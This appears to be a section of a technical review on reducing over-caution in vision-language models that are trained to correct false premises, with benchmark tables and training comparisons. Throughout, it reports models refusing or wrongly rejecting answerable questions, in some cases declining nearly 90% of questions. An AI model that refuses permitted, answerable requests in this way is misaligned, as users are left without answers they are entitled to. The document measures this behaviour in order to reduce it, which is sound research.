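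Vision-language models can also decline too often without any training on false premises. Moratelli, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Deflection and Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested 2025 models on questions that require outside knowledge, many of them about pictures. The researchers supplied passages or images as evidence and told the models to rely only on these. They call it deflection when a model declines to answer. It is the right response when all the evidence is irrelevant, but usually a mistake when the evidence contains the answer:

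| Model | Declined, irrelevant evidence only | Declined, correct evidence only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 88.3% | 41.7% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | 83.8% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.1% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5 | 61.2% | 14.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 13.7% | 5.1% |

Most of the models that were best at declining when necessary also declined most often when they should have answered. The questions were answerable, since Moratelli and colleagues kept only those that at least one of four open models could answer with the correct evidence.

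They also varied how firmly the instructions told the models to decline when unsure. With correct and irrelevant evidence mixed together, Mistral-Small-3.1 answered 57.7% of questions correctly without such an instruction and 9.2% with the strictest one. Its wrong answers fell from 25.4% to 0.9%, but it declined 89.9% of the questions. Claude Opus 4's correct answers fell much less, from 37.7% to 32.0%. Because the same instruction can affect models so differently, a developer who adds a warning about false premises to a trained model's instructions should repeat the true-premise test with the warning in place.

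## Reducing over-caution while keeping the ability to correct false premises

A quarter of Antidote's training questions had true premises, yet the models rejected more true premises after training than before. Adding true-premise questions is therefore not enough to prevent over-caution. The level of caution also depends on how closely those questions match the false-premise ones, which answers the model learns to avoid, and how much training can change the model.

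### Matching the two kinds of question

A model trained on false-premise questions can learn to deny the object in every open question. This rule gives wrong answers only on open questions with true premises, such as "What colour is the bus?" when a bus is visible. Adding existence questions about visible objects, such as "Is there a bus?", doesn't stop the model from learning the rule, because it can use the picture for existence questions alone.

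The false-premise and true-premise questions should match in subject matter as well as form. If the false-premise questions mostly ask about brands and the true-premise ones about colours, the model can learn to object to questions about brands. The safest design pairs the same question with two pictures, one with the object and one without, so that the model has to use the picture to tell whether the premise is true. Antidote and HalluVL-DPO instead use separate questions about the present and absent objects in each generated picture, which makes such shortcuts more likely.

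Text-only work also supports mixing answerable questions into the training data. FalseQA, a 2023 dataset, pairs false-premise questions with revised versions whose premises are true. Mixing a few ordinary questions into the training let models do well on both false-premise and general questions. Ordinary questions help a model keep its general ability to answer, but the revised versions guard more directly against rejecting valid questions, because they resemble the questions the model is learning to dispute.

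### Choosing the answers to avoid

HalluVL-DPO uses two kinds of pairs for true-premise questions. Plain pairs can contrast "The bus is red" with "There is no bus", while attribute pairs contrast "The bus is red" with "The bus is blue".

Khayatan and colleagues removed one kind of pair at a time and retrained the model, keeping the total at 20,000 pairs. For most kinds, the removal mainly hurt performance on tests with similar questions. Removing the attribute pairs hurt performance on all the benchmarks, generally more than removing the plain pairs did. The two kinds make up equal shares of the mixture, so the difference isn't due to one being more common. A likely explanation is that attribute pairs reward only getting the detail right.

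Plain pairs are still useful alongside attribute pairs because only the plain ones can penalise the model for denying a visible object. Higher benchmark scores can coincide with more wrongful rejections, and even with both kinds of pair in the mixture, the trained models rejected between 24% and 30% of CP-Bench's true premises. A larger share of plain pairs might lower that rate, which is worth testing directly.

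The effect of training also depends on which model wrote the answers. When Khayatan and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-7B on pairs made by LLaVA, it kept its ability to recognize objects, but its corrections improved less. Pairs made by Qwen2-VL-7B strongly improved LLaVA's corrections but lowered its recognition score, which averages accuracy on present and absent objects. Even if a training set works well for one model, developers may therefore need to test for over-caution again when they use it on another.

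### How far to change the model

With LoRA, the adapted version of a table of weights W is:

W′ = W + (α / r) × B × A

B and A are two thin tables of new numbers, and α sets the size of the correction. Their narrow dimension, r, is called the rank. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 64, B and A together hold 2 × 4,096 × 64, or about 524,000. Doubling the rank doubles that total and allows more complex changes to the model.

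Wu and colleagues kept α at twice the rank and compared four ranks, along with SFT on the same self-corrected answers. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, using the development half of CP-Bench:

| Training | CP-Bench, F1 | POPE, F1 | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4% | 86.1% | 64.3 |
| DPO, rank 32 | 12.7% | 86.7% | 64.1 |
| DPO, rank 64 | 82.9% | 87.9% | 65.4 |
| DPO, rank 128 | 87.8% | 85.7% | 47.3 |
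| DPO, rank 256 | Model collapsed | Model collapsed | Model collapsed |
| SFT | 67.8% | 85.1% | 59.6 |

Rank 64 is the clear choice here, but the scores don't change smoothly with rank. Rank 32 had almost no effect on CP-Bench scores, although it reduced invented content in the model's image descriptions.

SFT did worse than rank-64 DPO on all three tests, which Wu and colleagues attribute to SFT not using the rejected answers. SFT scored 67.8% on CP-Bench, but a model that rejected every premise would score 66.7%. A score of about 68% could come from a model that corrects 55% of false premises and wrongly rejects 7% of true ones, or from one that corrects every false premise and wrongly rejects 95% of true ones. The table therefore can't show whether SFT causes more over-caution than DPO.

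Rank 128 isn't always too high, however. Khayatan and colleagues chose it for LLaVA-1.5-7B after a search, and the model's MM-Vet score fell only from 38.0 to 35.6 with weighted HalluVL-DPO training. They also used batches of 16 pairs, compared with 64 in their rebuild of Antidote's original settings, so one pass through 20,000 pairs makes 1,250 updates instead of about 313. Rank, batch size and training data all affect how much the model changes, so a rank that is safe in one project may not be safe in another.

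Training less isn't a complete solution either, because it reduced over-caution mainly by making the model correct fewer false premises. In the rebuilt Antidote, acceptance of true premises fell by about 0.36 points for each percentage point gained in correction with the original settings, and by 0.38 with the settings chosen by search. A better balance would have to come from changing what the model learns.

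More data of the same kind may not help much. In HalluVL-DPO, LLaVA's correction rate on HalluScope levelled off at around 20,000 pairs.

### Training on questions with an answerable part

KoNA's training set takes a different approach. Most of its questions have one part to answer and another to correct or decline, so a blanket refusal is never the right response. Kim and colleagues trained two small models, InternVL3-2B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, in two stages:

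1. SFT on 1,200 items: 1,000 compound questions, 100 single questions that call for a correction or refusal, and 100 fully answerable questions.
2. Reinforcement learning with GRPO on another 100 items: 80 compound questions and 20 fully answerable ones.

The items cover all five of KoNA's reasons for not complying, so only about a fifth of them concern false premises.

In the second stage, GPT-5-mini judges whether an answer properly handles the part that needs correcting or declining, and whether the rest is factually right. An answer that fails the first test gets a reward of 0. One that passes both gets 1, and one that passes only the first loses 0.3. Take the sign that shows two small cats without collars, and the question "Are the three small cats wearing collars?":

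| Answer | Corrects the number? | Right about the collars? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No, and there are only two small cats." | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| "Yes, but there are only two small cats." | Yes | No | 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 |
| "No, they aren't." | No | Yes | 0 |

Kim and colleagues sampled four answers per question. If the fourth answer here also failed to correct the number, the group's average would be (1 + 0.7 + 0 + 0) / 4, or 0.425. The second answer would be above average, so training would make it more likely, although it invents collars. It would fall below average only once most of the model's answers were better. The small penalty gives priority to correction, but it also means that training can reinforce some answers with wrong facts.

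The next table shows the results on false premises, together with accuracy on fully answerable questions from all five categories. "SFT on all items" uses the full 1,300 without a second stage:

| Model and training | Single false-premise questions | Compound false-premise questions | Fully answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B, original | 40% | 10% | 77% |
| SFT without answerable questions | 92% | 83% | 38% |
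| SFT with answerable questions | 92% | 82% | 60% |
| SFT on all items | 82% | 77% | 62% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 86% | 82% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, original | 35% | 9% | 73% |
| SFT without answerable questions | 89% | 80% | 53% |
| SFT with answerable questions | 86% | 74% | 64% |
| SFT on all items | 79% | 82% | 65% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 86% | 72% | 71% |

InternVL3-2B's accuracy on answerable questions fell by half when its training data included none. Including compound questions was not enough to prevent this, even though each has a part that the model should answer. The model had apparently learned that every question contained something to dispute or decline. Adding just 100 answerable questions recovered more than half of the loss in both InternVL3-2B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B. This barely reduced InternVL3-2B's performance on false premises, but lowered Qwen2.5-VL-3B's by three to six percentage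 points.

GRPO recovered most of the rest. The fairest comparison is with SFT on all items, because both versions were trained on the same number of items. GRPO scored eight points higher on answerable questions for InternVL3-2B and six points higher for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. With 50 items instead of 100, accuracy on answerable questions was no better than after SFT, and increasing the number to 150 brought no consistent further gain.

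Smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. InternVL3-2B scored 92% on single false-premise questions after SFT on 1,200 items and 82% after SFT on 1,300 very similar ones. Another 100 items of the same kind should not make a model much worse, so repeated runs would probably differ by several points.

The final InternVL3-2B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B models still lost seven and two points, respectively, on answerable questions. If they lost as much on questions with true premises, the gains on compound false-premise questions would outnumber the new failures once about 9% of users' questions had a false premise for InternVL3-2B, or 3% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. These thresholds are rough because the published average combines true-premise questions with those from KoNA's other four categories. A drop in that average could also reflect incomplete answers instead of denials.

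Results on other tests are fairly reassuring. On MOSSBench, which contains harmless requests that look harmful, refusals rose from 1% to 4% for InternVL3-2B and from 2% to 5% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. MOSSBench measures over-refusal for safety reasons, so a good result doesn't rule out wrongful rejection. InternVL3-2B's POPE score rose by one point, but its MMBench score fell from 80% to 76%.

Kim and colleagues also tested the models on 250 questions from VizWiz-VQA, a collection of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs. After training, the share of questions handled properly rose from 32% to 72% for InternVL3-2B and from 39% to 73% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. This is good evidence that the training carries over to real users' questions. But the researchers selected questions with at least one unanswerable part, so the test can't measure how often the models would object to an ordinary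 question from a blind user.

### Instructions and examples

A developer can also leave the model's weights alone and change its instructions. Kim and colleagues tried a guidance prompt that told models to answer directly if a question was fully answerable and not to accept incorrect premises. It also covered KoNA's four other categories. In a separate test, they put five worked examples before each question. These are the scores on false premises, with single questions first and compound questions second:

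| Model | No extra prompt | Guidance prompt | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 40% / 10% | 21% / 10% | 42% / 14% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 35% / 9% | 46% / 8% | 35% / 11% |
| InternVL3-78B | 35% / 12% | 54% / 16% | 53% / 18% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88% / 40% | 89% / 57% | 86% / 37% |
| GPT-5 | 63% / 14% | 72% / 18% | 79% / 21% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 78% / 38% | 86% / 53% | 68% / 32% |

The guidance helped Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Gemini-2.5-Flash most, on compound questions. It did not help InternVL3-2B, whose score on single questions fell by almost half. The five examples were no more reliable and lowered both of Gemini-2.5-Flash's scores. Neither prompt brought any model close to the 72% and 82% that the two small models reached on compound questions after training.

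Kim and colleagues measured accuracy on fully answerable questions without these prompts but not with them, so how much over-caution the prompts cause is unknown. The worked examples seem more likely to cause it because all five contain something to correct or decline, much like the SFT data that halved InternVL3-2B's accuracy on answerable questions. Replacing one or two with ordinary questions would be easy to test.

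Suresh and colleagues found that an instruction's effect depends on its position as well as its meaning. An instruction to refuse when the picture lacked enough evidence raised InternVL3-8B's refusals by 39 percentage points when it came before the question and 31 when it came after. The same instruction raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusals by 30 points when it came before the question and 45 when it came after. A vaguer instruction, which told models to refuse any request that "should not be answered" and didn't mention evidence, raised refusals by 18 to 41 points across the three models.

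All the questions in this comparison were unanswerable, so it can't show how many good answers the same instructions would have suppressed.

### Changing how the model produces its answer

Suresh and colleagues' other method, which pushes a model's internal state towards refusal, had a smaller effect than the instructions about evidence. They did test it on requests that the models should fulfil, and found no general refusal to describe pictures and no detectable loss on MMMU, a general test of understanding pictures and text. However, neither test includes matched true-premise questions. The method may also increase refusals without increasing corrections, since a model could decline to name a car's brand without telling the user that there is no car in the picture.

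Khayatan and colleagues tested visual contrastive decoding (VCD) on both true and false premises. VCD compares the model's output for the original picture with its output for a distorted copy, and favours words that depend on the original. On CP-Bench, it raised Qwen2-VL-7B's correction rate from 19.2% to 23.8% and left its acceptance of true premises almost unchanged, at 88.4%. With VCD, LLaVA still accepted every true premise but corrected only 1.8% of false ones. VCD avoided the rise in wrongful rejections that came with training, but both models still left most false premises uncorrected.

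### A second look when an object seems to be missing

The selective method that Guo and colleagues developed has the best evidence on both kinds of premise. Telling Qwen3-VL-30B to verify that the named object was present had greatly improved its answers about missing objects, but it had also made some answers about visible ones worse. Guo and colleagues therefore use their probe to decide when to give that instruction:

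1. The model processes the picture and the question, and the probe reads its routing probabilities for the object's name.
2. If the probe's absence score is below a threshold, the model answers normally.
3. If the score reaches the threshold, the model starts again with an added instruction to verify that the object is there and to say so if it isn't.

These are the shares of correct answers on the hand-checked pairs, counting pictures with and without the object:

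| Model | First collection, normal | First collection, selective review | OBER, normal | OBER, selective review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 66.8% | 89.0% | 83.4% | 95.6% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 80.0% | 93.4% | 93.9% | 95.3% |

On the first collection, Qwen3-VL-30B would score about 86.3% if it were given the instruction for every picture. This is the average of 83.2% on pictures with an erased object and 89.3% on pictures that contained the object. Selective review scored 89.0% because it left most of the good answers alone. The probe sent nearly all the pictures with an erased object for review, so accuracy on those should have been close to 83%. Given the overall score, that implies about 95% on pictures that contained the object, where the model scored 96.3% when it never reviewed and 89.3% when it always did.

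On OBER, where the probe flagged most of the visible objects as missing, the needless reviews did limited harm. Qwen3-VL-30B scored 95.6% overall, so its accuracy on the pictures with the object must have been at least 91%, even if it answered every question about an erased object correctly. The reviews mainly added time, because each one makes the model process the input again.

This is a promising way to separate detecting a missing object from disputing a premise, but it needs access to the model's routers, and the threshold needs recalibrating for new kinds of pictures. Both test sets were small. The method targets missing objects, so it doesn't address wrong counts or misread text.

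### Checking a trained model before release

A simple formula can show whether a trained model is an improvement on the original. Let p be the expected share of questions with a false premise, and let ΔC and ΔW be the increases in the correction rate and the wrongful rejection rate. Let h be the harm of leaving a false premise uncorrected, relative to the harm of rejecting a true one. Training does more good than harm if:

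p × ΔC × h > (1 − p) × ΔW

For LLaVA-1.5-13B after Antidote, ΔC is about 0.687 and ΔW is about 0.072. If p is 5% instead of the 2% assumed earlier, the break-even value of h falls from about 5 to about 2.

The formula is only as good as the measurements behind it, and it leaves out other damage. Each of these checks would catch a failure that has already occurred or a weakness in an existing test:

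| Check | Failure or weakness it addresses |
|---|---|
| Ask matched true-premise and false-premise questions before and after training, and report both rates. | Qwen2-VL-7B's general scores held steady while it went from rejecting 12% of true premises to 30%. |
| Use several thousand ordinary true-premise questions if the expected rejection rate is low. | Five rejections in 500 questions can't distinguish a rate of 0.4% from one of 2.3%. |
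| Have people check the pictures behind the apparent wrongful rejections. | Nearly 5% of the audited "present" labels in PVFH-Bench were wrong. |
| Count denials, unexplained refusals and hedges separately. | CP-Bench's judging rules can count "I can't tell" as a denial. |
| Include fully answerable questions with two parts. | InternVL3-2B's accuracy on KoNA's answerable questions fell from 77% to 38% when training left them out. |
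| Ask directly about objects that are present. | LLaVA's recognition of present objects fell from 95% to 84% after weighted HalluVL-DPO training. |
| Read a sample of the corrections. | A KoNA-trained model rightly rejected "SHIW" as the word on a shirt, then misread "SHOW" as "SHUW". |
| Run general benchmarks. | Antidote at rank 128 improved on CP-Bench but lost 17 points on MMBench compared with the original model. |
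| Repeat the tests with the product's own instructions, and without them. | Mistral-Small-3.1 declined 89.9% of questions under the strictest instruction to decline when unsure. |
| Test on pictures from a new source. | Guo and colleagues' probe flagged most of the visible objects in OBER as missing. |
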